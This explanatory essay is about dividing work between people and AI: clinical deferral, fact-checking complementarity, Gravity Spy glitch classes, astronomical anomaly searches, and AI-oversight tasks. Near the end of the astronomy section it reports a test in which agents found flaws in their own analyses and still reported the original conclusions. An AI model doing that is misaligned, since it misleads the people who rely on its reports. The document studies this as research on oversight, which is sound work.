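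Another suggestion is availability bias, people's tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily, and the clinician may stop looking for other causes. This can happen only when an AI answers part of a case and declines the rest. The camera-trap task had a single question, which may be one reason mentioning the deferral helped there.

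Experience with such tools might reduce the problem. Missed treatments were 2 points higher with deferral than without AI among the 78 clinicians who had already used a decision support tool at work, and 13 points higher among the 181 who hadn't. The study was too small to test this difference properly, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

A doctor who treats a model's abstention as an all-clear may be drawing the opposite of the right conclusion. Suppose 8% of patients have COPD, and a well-calibrated model abstains when it puts the probability between 30% and 70%. At least 30% of the patients on whom it abstains will have the disease, nearly four times the usual rate, so the abstention should make a doctor more suspicious. The clinicians in the experiment could not have reasoned this way, because the researchers hid the model's scores when they were wrong,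 not when they were uncertain. Doctors need to know why a model abstains before they can conclude anything from the abstention.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that how people interpret an abstention depends on the reason they have been given for it. In the experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions. Some had an AI adviser that always made a recommendation. The others were told that theirs would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the decisions it displayed "No advice available."

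Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, those whose adviser had sometimes abstained accepted its advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those whose adviser never had. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Abstaining can therefore affect how people treat the answers an AI does give.

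The experiment never left out the reason or changed it, so it can't show how much the reason mattered. The experts' behaviour may also have another explanation, which is that two pointless corrections might well have put them off the advice. In the cases where one group saw no advice, the other group saw a recommendation to choose a particular good option, even if they had already picked another that was just as good.

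### Passing on an uncertain prediction

A message could tell the doctor that the model puts the probability of COPD between 30% and 70%. That would prevent the misreading, but it would reveal part of the prediction, and a study of radiologists suggests that people handle uncertain predictions badly.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions and found no improvement in their average accuracy. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Moehring explained that the average combined two opposite effects. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident, particularly when it was confident that a patient didn't have a condition. When it was uncertain, they did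 worse than with no AI, and these uncertain cases are the ones a confidence threshold hands over to people.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as evidence independent of their own judgments, although both were based on the same X-rays.

To see why the second mistake matters most when the AI is uncertain, suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. An X-ray shows a shadow that is six times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in those without. The radiologist should multiply the odds by six. The AI picks up the same shadow and also reports 40%. It has added nothing, but a radiologist who treats the report as fresh evidence will multiply by six again:

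shadow counted once: 1/9 × 6 = 2/3, a probability of 40%

shadow counted twice: 1/9 × 6 × 6 = 4, a probability of 80%

The judgement has changed from "probably not pneumonia" to "probably pneumonia", although nobody has learned anything new. The change would be smaller for radiologists who also gave the AI too little weight.

The radiologists did improve when given contextual information the AI lacked. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case either to the AI or to a person who doesn't see the AI's prediction.

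### Handing over 280 sentences

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied which cases to hand over to people and what to send with them. The cases were 1,918 sentences from the company's chatbot, and the task was to judge whether each was accurate. Trained fact-checkers had supplied the correct labels.

Their AI fact-checker splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. It runs on Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. They measured confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority. With two possible verdicts, confidence ranges from 0.5 to 1.

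Overall, the AI was clearly better than the people, whom the researchers had recruited online without requiring any experience of fact-checking. It was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of the people who had checked a sentence was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people's majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Jain and colleagues used people's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the other 1,638, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%:

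extra correct verdicts = 280 × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 30

gain in accuracy = 30 / 1,918 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

new accuracy = 87.7% + 1.6 = 89.3%

The gain is small because people took over less than 15% of the sentences and were only 11 percentage points more accurate than the AI on those. An average of 5.5 people checked each sentence, so it took about 1,500 human judgments to get 30 more sentences right. By the cost rule for deferral, this checking is worthwhile only if it costs less per sentence than about 11% of the harm done by a wrong verdict.

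Jain and colleagues used the same sentences to choose the threshold and to measure the result, which probably inflates the result slightly. But the improvement over the AI alone didn't depend on that exact threshold, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also produced one.

### Ten kinds of help

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people judge the sentences it had handed over, even though it was worse than people at judging them. They compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output, which consisted of search results, evidence (word-for-word quotations from web pages), reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a debate, in which one output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't.

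The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for five of the groups. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
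| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the group that saw search results and evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, did significantly better than the unaided group. The evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Web pages can contain the answer even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them.

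Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdicts as well as the evidence helped them more when the AI was right, but many followed it when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same on other sentences, adding the reasoning and verdicts would beat showing the evidence alone only where the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. It was right on 60.5% of the sentences handed over to people. A developer who tested both kinds of help on all the sentences, most of which the AI gets right, could easily choose the wrong one for the sentences people receive.

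The debate seems to have made little difference either way, though better debates might help more. It was twice as long as the next longest kind of help, so people may have stopped reading, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides.

People followed wrong verdicts despite warnings. The instructions described the assistant as still learning and prone to mistakes, and every output carried a warning to be careful. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered to double people's pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong.

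These results bear on what the payment service's monitor should send to an engineer. Adobe's system sends its best hypothesis, tagged as uncertain. A message closer to the fact-checking result would explain why the monitor couldn't classify the alert and state that the alert may or may not be a real fault. It would include the relevant log lines and measurements, but not the guess that the bank is offline. The radiologists' results also suggest adding information the monitor didn't have, such as a note that the shop changed its banking software that morning.

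None of these experiments involved engineers. Leaving out the guess also has drawbacks. People took longer over each sentence with every kind of help, and those who saw only search results took longest. During a major failure, an engineer may not have time to read the logs without a suggestion of where to start. The monitor also selects which log lines to send as evidence, and it may leave out the one that matters.

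### What changes with practice

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with more people per sentence so they could use majority verdicts again. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people worked unaided.

The evidence may not account for all of that difference. The 89.3% came from the first round of the study, while the repeat was open to everyone who had taken part since. In a later round with more practised people, unaided individuals judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Seeing the evidence no longer gave people a significant advantage, and those who saw the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0%, which was worse than unaided people.

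Practised people probably find much of the evidence themselves. They are also right more often than the AI on these sentences, so following it is more likely to lower their accuracy.

| People's contribution in the later round | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (AI alone) | 87.7% |
| Unaided | 90.3% |
| With search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| With the AI's full output | 88.9% |

Handing the doubtful sentences to people still improved on the AI alone, whatever kind of help people saw. A deferral rule trained on people's first-round answers would have underestimated their accuracy in the last round, but here the error would have made little difference to which sentences they received. The best confidence threshold for handing over a sentence stayed at or below 0.75 with every kind of help tested, because the AI was still more accurate than practised people when its confidence was high.

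## Interpreting cases that fit no known category

The clinicians and fact-checkers in those experiments were judging questions that already had an answer, such as whether a patient had pneumonia. An engineer who receives the digital wallet's error messages may find that no existing category fits them. The messages may need a new category, or "bank offline" may have been covering two different faults. It's also possible that payments are fine and a broken logging program is producing nonsense.

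If the engineer changes the list of categories, they have to retrain the classifier on the new list. Astronomers have done this for years.

### How a new kind of noise got a name

LIGO's two detectors, in Louisiana and Washington State, detect gravitational waves by measuring changes in length of about 10⁻¹⁸ metres. They are so sensitive that a passing train can disturb them. Short bursts of noise, called glitches, can hide a gravitational wave or look like one. From 2015 to spring 2020, the detectors recorded more than 1.4 million glitches and only about 100 likely gravitational waves, according to *Gravity Spy* (Zevin, Jackson and colleagues, 2023).

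In the Gravity Spy project, a classifier and members of the public sort the glitches together. Software turns each glitch into images that plot frequency against time, and the classifier gives the glitch a probability for each known class. Beginners receive glitches classified with high confidence, while experienced volunteers receive the doubtful ones. Any volunteer can answer "none of the above". By 2023, more than 32,000 registered volunteers had helped make over 7.4 million classifications, though the median volunteer made two. Volunteers had also drafted more than 30 proposals for new classes, which a small group of enthusiasts looks for.

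One proposal, in March 2019, was for a class called Sparrow, made up of short bursts between 25 and 40 Hz. Volunteers debated on the forum whether particular glitches were sparrows, crowns or serpents, and gathered more examples with a tool that finds similar images. The class eventually became Crown. Meanwhile, LIGO's experts had noticed that many glitches labelled Scattered Light were too short, and that the label "none of the above" was common on days when the ground shook more. They called the new noise Fast Scattering.

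Soni, Berry and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering features in gravitational-wave data*, tested whether experts and volunteers had found the same class of glitch. They trained one classifier on the experts' 400 examples and another on the volunteers' 265. The experts' classifier gave its new label to over 99% of the glitches that the volunteers' classifier labelled Crown, and the volunteers' classifier labelled as Crown about 85% of the glitches that the experts' classifier put in its new class. This match is good evidence that the class is real, although the two discoveries weren't completely independent. Some volunteers read LIGO's public logs, and one log entry described the noise's shape.

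It was also the most common class at the Louisiana site, making up 27% of all glitches. Once the classifier had labelled tens of thousands of examples, the researchers could distinguish two versions of the noise. One increased with ground motion from ocean waves, and the other with trains, thunderstorms and human activity.

The old classifier had labelled all 400 of the experts' examples as Scattered Light with more than 90% confidence, so a monitoring system that referred only low-confidence cases to people would not have referred any of them.

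### When a correct explanation isn't a new class

*Hunting for new glitches in LIGO data using community science* (Mackenzie, Berry and colleagues, 2025) reviews two later proposals. By then the project had 37,000 volunteers. The first was for a new class, Photon Calibrator Meadow, made up of glitches that look like a field of small flames. Volunteers correctly suspected that the cause was a calibration device that LIGO staff had reported as faulty on the same day. Most of the glitches occurred within one hour, and they stopped after the repair. The project decided not to add the class because it would probably have no further examples and would only confuse volunteers and the classifier.

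The second, Vibration, was for irregular bursts lasting one to four seconds. Microphone records showed that 90% of the volunteers' examples from Louisiana coincided with thunderstorms. The volunteers had suggested three possible subclasses, but they knew only the date of each glitch. The reviewers had exact times and found that glitches from the three subclasses often occurred within seconds of one another, so they accepted Vibration as a single class.

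In the first case, the volunteers had found a pattern and a likely cause, but these didn't justify a category. Whether a category is worth having depends on what people will use it for, and they can't learn that from an image of a glitch.

This work is slow, and a proposal for a class called Vibration, which volunteers made in May 2019, wasn't decided until 2025. Zevin and colleagues explain that reviewing a proposal takes experts a lot of time, and that the students they trained to help soon moved on. An accepted collection becomes the start of a training set, but retraining the classifier isn't automatic and has taken longer than planned. LIGO's scientists often need labels almost immediately, so they have come to rely on the classifier's. In response, the project has asked volunteers to spend less effort refining known labels and more on finding new classes.

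KAGRA, a detector in Japan, has no volunteers to label its glitches. *Glitch noise classification in KAGRA O3GK observing data* (2025) describes an alternative, using software to group similar glitches without labels. This can suggest classes quickly, but someone still has to find out what causes the glitches in each group.

### Searching Hubble's archive

Gravity Spy's classifier has a list of classes, but AnomalyMatch, a program from the European Space Agency, only estimates whether an image is the sort of anomaly its user wants. O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, used it to search small images cut from the Hubble telescope's archive for edge-on protoplanetary disks, which are disks of gas and dust around young stars, seen from the side. They started with three examples.

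Gómez, Ruhberg and colleagues (2025), in *AnomalyMatch*, describe the method, which works as a loop:

1. A neural network trains on the labelled images and a pool of unlabelled ones, then scores the pool from 0 to 1. When it is confident about a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled image, training pushes it to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy.
2. The program ranks the images by score.
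3. A person inspects as many as they like, usually starting at the top.
4. The person names what they see. They may recognise a particular kind of galaxy, but the network receives only "anomalous" or "nominal" (ordinary).
5. The network retrains with the new labels.
6. The program ranks the images again, which brings up different ones.

O'Ryan and Gómez had 1,400 labelled images, 375 of them anomalies. The network then scored all 99.6 million images in two and a half days. They took the 5,000 highest-scoring images and removed duplicates, which left 1,339. O'Ryan sorted these by eye and by searching the literature. The table shows some of the results.

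| O'Ryan's classification | Number | Already in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Merging galaxies | 629 | 212 |
| Odd galaxies that fit no specific class | 164 | 60 |
| Ordinary images | 163 | 60 |
| Candidate gravitational lenses | 140 | 54 |
| Unknown | 43 | 0 |
| Edge-on protoplanetary disks | 2 | 2 |

ESA/Hubble's *Researchers discover hundreds of cosmic anomalies with help from AI* (2026) puts the number of true anomalies at more than 1,300, but removing the ordinary images leaves 1,176. The paper also reports that 810 of the 1,339 had not been mentioned in the literature before, a count that seems to include some ordinary images.

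O'Ryan couldn't classify the 43 unknown objects, some of which may not be galaxies, and published them for others to examine. That seems better than forcing them into a class. He sorted objects after the network had been trained, so the names he gave went into a catalogue and were not used to train it. In Gravity Spy, by contrast, an accepted name becomes a new class that the classifier can assign.

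### Where the loop breaks

What a program flags as unusual often differs from what a scientist would. *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (2026), which describes a similar program called Astronomaly, explains that algorithms flag camera artefacts as anomalies even though they have no scientific interest. User feedback corrects this fairly well. Gómez and colleagues report that artefacts drop down the ranking after a user labels one or two of them as ordinary.

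Feedback doesn't help as much when people disagree about what is interesting. Gómez and colleagues tested AnomalyMatch on about 65,000 galaxies that volunteers had already judged. About 2,050 galaxies counted as odd if at least 80% of volunteers had to call them odd, and 289 did if the threshold was 95%. *Anomaly detection in Fink* (2026) describes a system that collects experts' reactions to unusual objects through a Telegram bot. Because experts differ, its developers plan to train a separate model for each one. Even the same feedback can produce different results. *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (2026) reports that three programs made different discoveries from the same data, and that the best program on one dataset was not the best on the other.

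Early labels can also influence what a search finds. O'Ryan and Gómez set out to find disks, kept labelling other interesting things that came up, and found no new disks. Mergers made up 47% of both their anomaly labels and the 1,339 results. Mergers are among the more common anomalies, and Hubble's images from the filter they used contain few disks, so the labels may not have produced this result. But the person running such a search could easily end up with more and more of whatever appeared first. Training for longer can make this worse. In a test on everyday photographs, the top 1,000 images contained 522 of the wanted objects after short training and 461 after training ten times as long, a drop that Gómez and colleagues attribute to overfitting the initial labels.

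The network isn't limited to what it has been given, though. It ranked lensed quasars highly before anyone had labelled one. (These are bright, distant objects that appear several times around a nearer galaxy.)

The hardest failure to detect occurs when the network gives a rare object a low anomaly score. O'Ryan inspected about one image in 74,000, all from the top of the ranking, so nobody knows how many anomalies lie further down. Some probably do, because large galaxies filled the whole frame and scored low, and the image preparation could hide faint features. In the test on 65,000 galaxies, the network gave scores below 0.2 to 112 galaxies that more than 90% of volunteers had called odd. Several were ring galaxies, a type the training labels had probably left out.

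That test also makes the Hubble results look less impressive. When the network started with 400 labels, of which a realistic six were anomalies, its top 1,000 images contained only about 105 odd galaxies, whereas O'Ryan judged 88% of his 1,339 images to be anomalies. The Hubble search selected a much smaller fraction of its top-ranked images, which should raise the percentage. But the researchers who ran it also chose what to label and what to count as a success, while in the test other people's votes decided.

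One remedy is to show people some of the cases that the classifier labels with high confidence, as Gravity Spy does with beginners. At the start of LIGO's fourth observing run, the classifier confidently labelled a new kind of glitch as Whistle, one of the first two classes that beginners learn. Volunteers noticed this before the science team did. But random checks work only for fairly common cases. If one image in 100,000 shows something rare that the classifier has missed, a random sample of 5,000 images has about a 5% chance of including such an image.

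### First results from Rubin

The Rubin Observatory in Chile will photograph the southern sky repeatedly for ten years and send an alert whenever something changes. According to *A Pilot Study to Verify the RR Lyrae Candidates* (2026), it had produced alerts in only a few areas of sky by 8 May 2026. Much of the preparation for finding anomalies in its data has used the Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF), an older survey in California. In *What ZTF Saw Where Rubin Looked* (2025), a team inspected 400 candidates from ZTF data on areas that Rubin had also observed. *Anomaly Hunter for Alerts* (2026) describes a program that found 87 top-ranked candidates in 25 days of live ZTF alerts. Its developers expect to find more with Rubin, but only after building a new training set from Rubin's alerts.

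People have already interpreted some of Rubin's images. *The Rubin Observatory Target-of-Opportunity System in the First Year of Operations* (2026) describes an on-call team that searched for new objects by subtracting older images from new ones. The team found many candidates, but also found that many apparent detections came from the way the older images, taken with a different camera, had been combined. As with the faulty calibrator, the correct interpretation was that nothing in the sky had caused these detections.

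### Whether AI models can do the interpreting

*Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (2026) argues that software can flag outliers but that deciding which ones are discoveries requires human judgement. This claim is worth testing now that language models can describe images, but the tests so far cover only part of it.

In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 15 examples from each of three sky surveys and asked it to tell real objects from artefacts. It averaged 93% accuracy, while specialised networks trained on far more examples commonly exceed 98%. Gemini also described each candidate, and twelve astronomers rated 200 of these descriptions above 4 out of 5 on average. When Gemini scored its own descriptions, low scores tended to go with wrong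 classifications. Adding a few of those difficult cases to the examples raised accuracy on one survey from 93.4% to 96.7%. As in the earlier loop, the model helps choose which cases people should inspect.

*AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, with 1,500 ZTF alerts divided equally among five classes. The best of 13 model set-ups, Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning, scored 60.6%, compared with 20% for guessing. A group of human experts scored 30.7%, but on a small subset, so the comparison is rough. Every model correctly identified fewer than 8% of active galactic nuclei (galaxies with a feeding black hole at the centre) and mostly called them variable stars. Each alert showed only an object's first detection, and Chen and colleagues suggest that models need to see how its brightness changes over time.

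Reasoning made Opus 4.7 more accurate, but also almost equally confident about easy and difficult alerts. When it retried 35 alerts it had been least sure about, it corrected many mistakes and kept all its right answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated itself higher on the second try but changed none of its answers. Newer models have since replaced both.

Both tests fixed the categories in advance, so neither shows whether a model can recognise that a category is missing. Parts of that job look feasible, since connecting an hour of strange glitches with a log entry about a faulty calibrator is much like the software diagnosis that agents already do fairly well. Acting on the discovery may be harder. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) cites a test in which agents carried out 800 analyses based on published papers. In 82.5% of them, the agent found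 a flaw in its own work and still reported the original conclusion. An agent like that could notice that a glitch doesn't look much like Scattered Light and still assign it to that category.

Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the images, sensor records and logs from before a new class was known, and checking whether it proposed the class and found the cause. They would need a glitch that appeared after the model's training ended, since current models' training data probably includes descriptions of Crown.

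## When dividing the work beats either party alone

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system became 1.6 points more accurate when people judged the sentences where its confidence was lowest, and it then did better than either the AI or the people alone. Researchers call this complementarity, and it is a harder standard to meet than improving a person's performance. If a doctor diagnoses 60% of patients correctly, an AI 80%, and the doctor using the AI 75%, the AI has helped the doctor, but they fall short of complementarity because the AI alone would have diagnosed more patients correctly.

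*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A positive g means the combination did better.

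| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involve deciding | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating content | +0.19 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

On average, the AI helped people, but the combination did worse than the better party alone. The gain on content-creation tasks is based on 34 of the 370 results and could be due to chance, although it differs significantly from the loss on decision tasks.

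Whether the combination beat both parties depended a good deal on which party was stronger alone. Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI was right 73% of the time at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews, and people with the AI scored 69%, so they would have done better to follow it every time. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

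In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments fixed in advance which parts of the task the person and the AI would each do. Their average effect was +0.22, but this is based on only four results and is too uncertain to show a gain. The meta-analysis is therefore mostly evidence about advice from AI systems that are now old, and it does not show whether dividing the work does better.

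The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same 74 papers. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also found out whether their answers were right, and with losses when they didn't. This could be why Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant overall effect of explanations. But the reanalysis compares separate studies, which may differ in other ways too.

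### Comparing people and the AI at each level of confidence

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) offers a way to work out which cases to give to whom. Suppose a well-calibrated AI gives a probability x that a statement is true. Anyone who follows the AI will be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). At x = 0.2, for instance, the AI's answer is "false", and it is right 80% of the time.

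They define V(x) as the probability that a person gives the right answer after seeing x and doing whatever checking they like. The rule for dividing the work is then:

- if V(x) < max(x, 1 − x), the AI decides
- otherwise, a person decides

A perfectly rational person would never do worse than max(x, 1 − x), because they could always follow the AI. Real people can do worse, and the AI should decide alone in the cases where they do.

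Once researchers have estimated V, they can predict how well other arrangements would work without testing each one. If the AI hides its probabilities for individual statements and tells people only that 57% of the group are true, the predicted accuracy is V(0.57). This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are given, not on how the AI arrived at it or expressed it. The assumption fails if people and the AI rely on the same evidence. For example, if the AI gives half the statements a probability of 0 and the other half a probability of 1, the average is 0.5, but people may be more accurate than V(0.5) if the statements the AI is sure about are also easy for them.

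To estimate V, the researchers recruited 1,501 people online in July 2024. Each judged 30 statements from a database based on Wikipedia, in which about 65% of statements are true. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20, which rose with the accuracy of their stated probabilities.

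People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But their accuracy differed from the AI's at most levels of confidence:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | People's accuracy, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

The AI did better than people when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and people did better in between. The best policy was therefore to give people the cases in that middle range and automate the rest.

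The curve also shows whether to tell people the AI's exact probability. Suppose there are two equally large groups of statements, and the AI gives those in one group a 24% chance of being true and those in the other 81%. People who see these figures average 76% accuracy, while the curve predicts about 63% if they are told only that about half of the statements are true. V is convex, meaning it bends upwards, so more precise probabilities either help or make no difference.

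### Five ways to divide the statements

In September 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested the predictions on new participants, who each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. The accuracy figures include the statements that the AI handled alone.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
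| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 points, a small complementarity gain. Nearly all of it came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability on their share added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, but showing it added 3.4 points when people had to decide every statement.

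The predictions were good, but people working without the AI did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also a little easier for people. A designer who relied on the predictions would still have picked the right policy.

The researchers also calculated how well a statistical model could do with both the AI's probability and the person's answer for every statement. It reached 75.3%, barely more than the best policy, so Pugnana and colleagues' method, which asks a person for information and combines it with the model's own, would have added little here.

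### Why people gave the AI too little weight

People who see an AI's probability and still do worse than the AI must be giving it too little weight relative to their own judgment. They may distrust the AI or trust themselves too much, and Agarwal and colleagues found mostly the latter. Statements that people reported as definitely false were true 29% of the time. The researchers estimate that correcting overconfidence would raise people's accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would raise it by 0.1.

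The earlier study of radiologists, which Agarwal and Moehring also worked on, found the opposite. A common model of how people combine evidence shows the difference:

odds a person reports = (AI's odds)ᵇ × (odds from the person's own evidence)ᶜ

If the two sources are independent and true and false answers are equally common, b and c should both be 1. The estimates were b = 0.8 and c = 1.6 for the fact-checkers, and b = 0.26 and c = 0.87 for the radiologists. Suppose the AI's probability is 80%, which is odds of 4, and the person's own evidence points to 30%, which is odds of 3/7:

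correct weights: 4 × 3/7 ≈ 1.71, a probability of 63%

fact-checkers: 4^0.8 × (3/7)^1.6 ≈ 0.78, a probability of 44%

radiologists: 4^0.26 × (3/7)^0.87 ≈ 0.69, a probability of 41%

Both groups would wrongly side against the AI, the fact-checkers because they overvalue their own evidence and the radiologists because they undervalue the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse. This is only a guess, since there is just one study of each group. If it is right, telling people how accurate the AI is would help radiologists more than amateurs.

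People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 100% than when it was 50%. This made their own judgment slightly worse on statements the AI rated very likely false, but had little effect on other statements.

### What happens when the AI improves

Because V describes people, the researchers could estimate what would happen with a better AI. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, access to web search and collected its probabilities for 5,000 of the statements. They then applied the V they had measured in 2024.

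| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see its probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements given to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, dividing the statements gains less than half a point over full automation. People would still receive about one statement in seven, but most of these lie near the edges of the middle range, where people barely do better than the AI. Having a person make every decision, which helped slightly with GPT-4o, would now lose more than three points.

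The gain may be even smaller than it looks. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of the statements on which Sol disagreed with the database, and in 12 the database's label was wrong or ambiguous. If that proportion held generally, Sol's real error rate would be closer to 5% than to 14%. But the gain could also be larger than estimated, because Sol's stated probabilities often seem to be rounded, which makes it harder to pick out the statements where a person would help.

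Nobody in the study worked with Sol. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a 60% probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o, but the statements to which Sol assigns middling probabilities may well be harder for people too. The estimate also covers only simple factual claims, most of which a good search can settle. A monitor for the payment service would have its own V, and an engineer who knows the service should add more than a stranger with a search engine.

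### Opportunity and risk

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied tasks people face when overseeing AI systems. They used eight sources to collect 3,957 questions, such as whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or whether a model's last message is deceptive. They recruited 416 people online, who made 35,613 judgments. They took the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

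They define two quantities. The opportunity is the share of questions that people get right and the AI gets wrong. The risk is the share that people get wrong and the AI gets right. For people working unaided and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results were as follows (the figures for both right and both wrong are calculated from the others):

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
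| **People wrong** | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

The AI was right on 65.3% of the questions and people on 62.5%. Someone who always picked the right answer when either party had it would score:

65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

This ceiling exceeds the AI's accuracy by the opportunity and people's accuracy by the risk. The largest possible gain over the better party is therefore the smaller of these two differences, here 12.7 points.

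The first condition for complementarity is that the two parties make different mistakes. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on 13% of the questions (0.375 × 0.347), but both were wrong on 22%. The extra 9 percentage points reduce the opportunity for complementarity, the share of questions that the more accurate party got wrong and the other got right, from 21.7% to 12.7%.

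People were better partners for either model than a second AI would have been, even though people alone were slightly less accurate than either model. On the test questions, Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash together could reach at most 74.9% accuracy, while pairing people with Sonnet gave 79.1% and pairing them with Gemini gave 78.1%.

The ceiling makes the prospects look better than they are. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a model scored below 70% in screening, and dropped several on which models were nearly perfect, so there may be much less to gain on other tasks. The ceiling also counts lucky guesses. If two people answered yes/no questions by tossing coins, each would be right half the time and their joint ceiling would be 75%, even though neither coin could be used to correct the other. The statistical model in the fact-checking experiment gives a more realistic ceiling, because it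 used only what people and the AI had reported.

### Telling whose answer to use

The coins lack a signal that shows whose answer to use, which is the second condition for a gain. Suppose a rule switches from the AI's answer to the person's on a share u of the opportunity cases and a share v of the risk cases. Compared with the AI alone, it changes accuracy by:

12.7u − 15.5v percentage points

Switching at random loses accuracy because it catches equal shares of the opportunity (12.7 points) and the larger risk (15.5 points). To gain accuracy, the rule must be more than 15.5/12.7, or about 1.22, times as likely to switch when the person is right and the AI wrong as in the reverse case. A rule that caught half the opportunity and a quarter of the risk would gain about 2.5 points.

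Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a question set, a confidence measure, a way of rescaling confidence, and a pairing of a model with aided or unaided people. For each configuration, they used the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which biases the comparison in favour of routing. Routing still did 0.3 points worse on average than the better party alone on the same question set.

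That is a tough comparison, because a designer may not know in advance which party will be better on a given set. Across all the test questions, some rules improved accuracy slightly. One compared agreement among the three people with agreement among five answers from the AI, then used the answer of the more consistent party. With Gemini and unaided people, it raised accuracy from 64.9% to 65.7%. It adopted 86 of the 418 human answers that would have corrected the AI, and the rise in accuracy implies that it also replaced about 60 correct AI answers with wrong ones.

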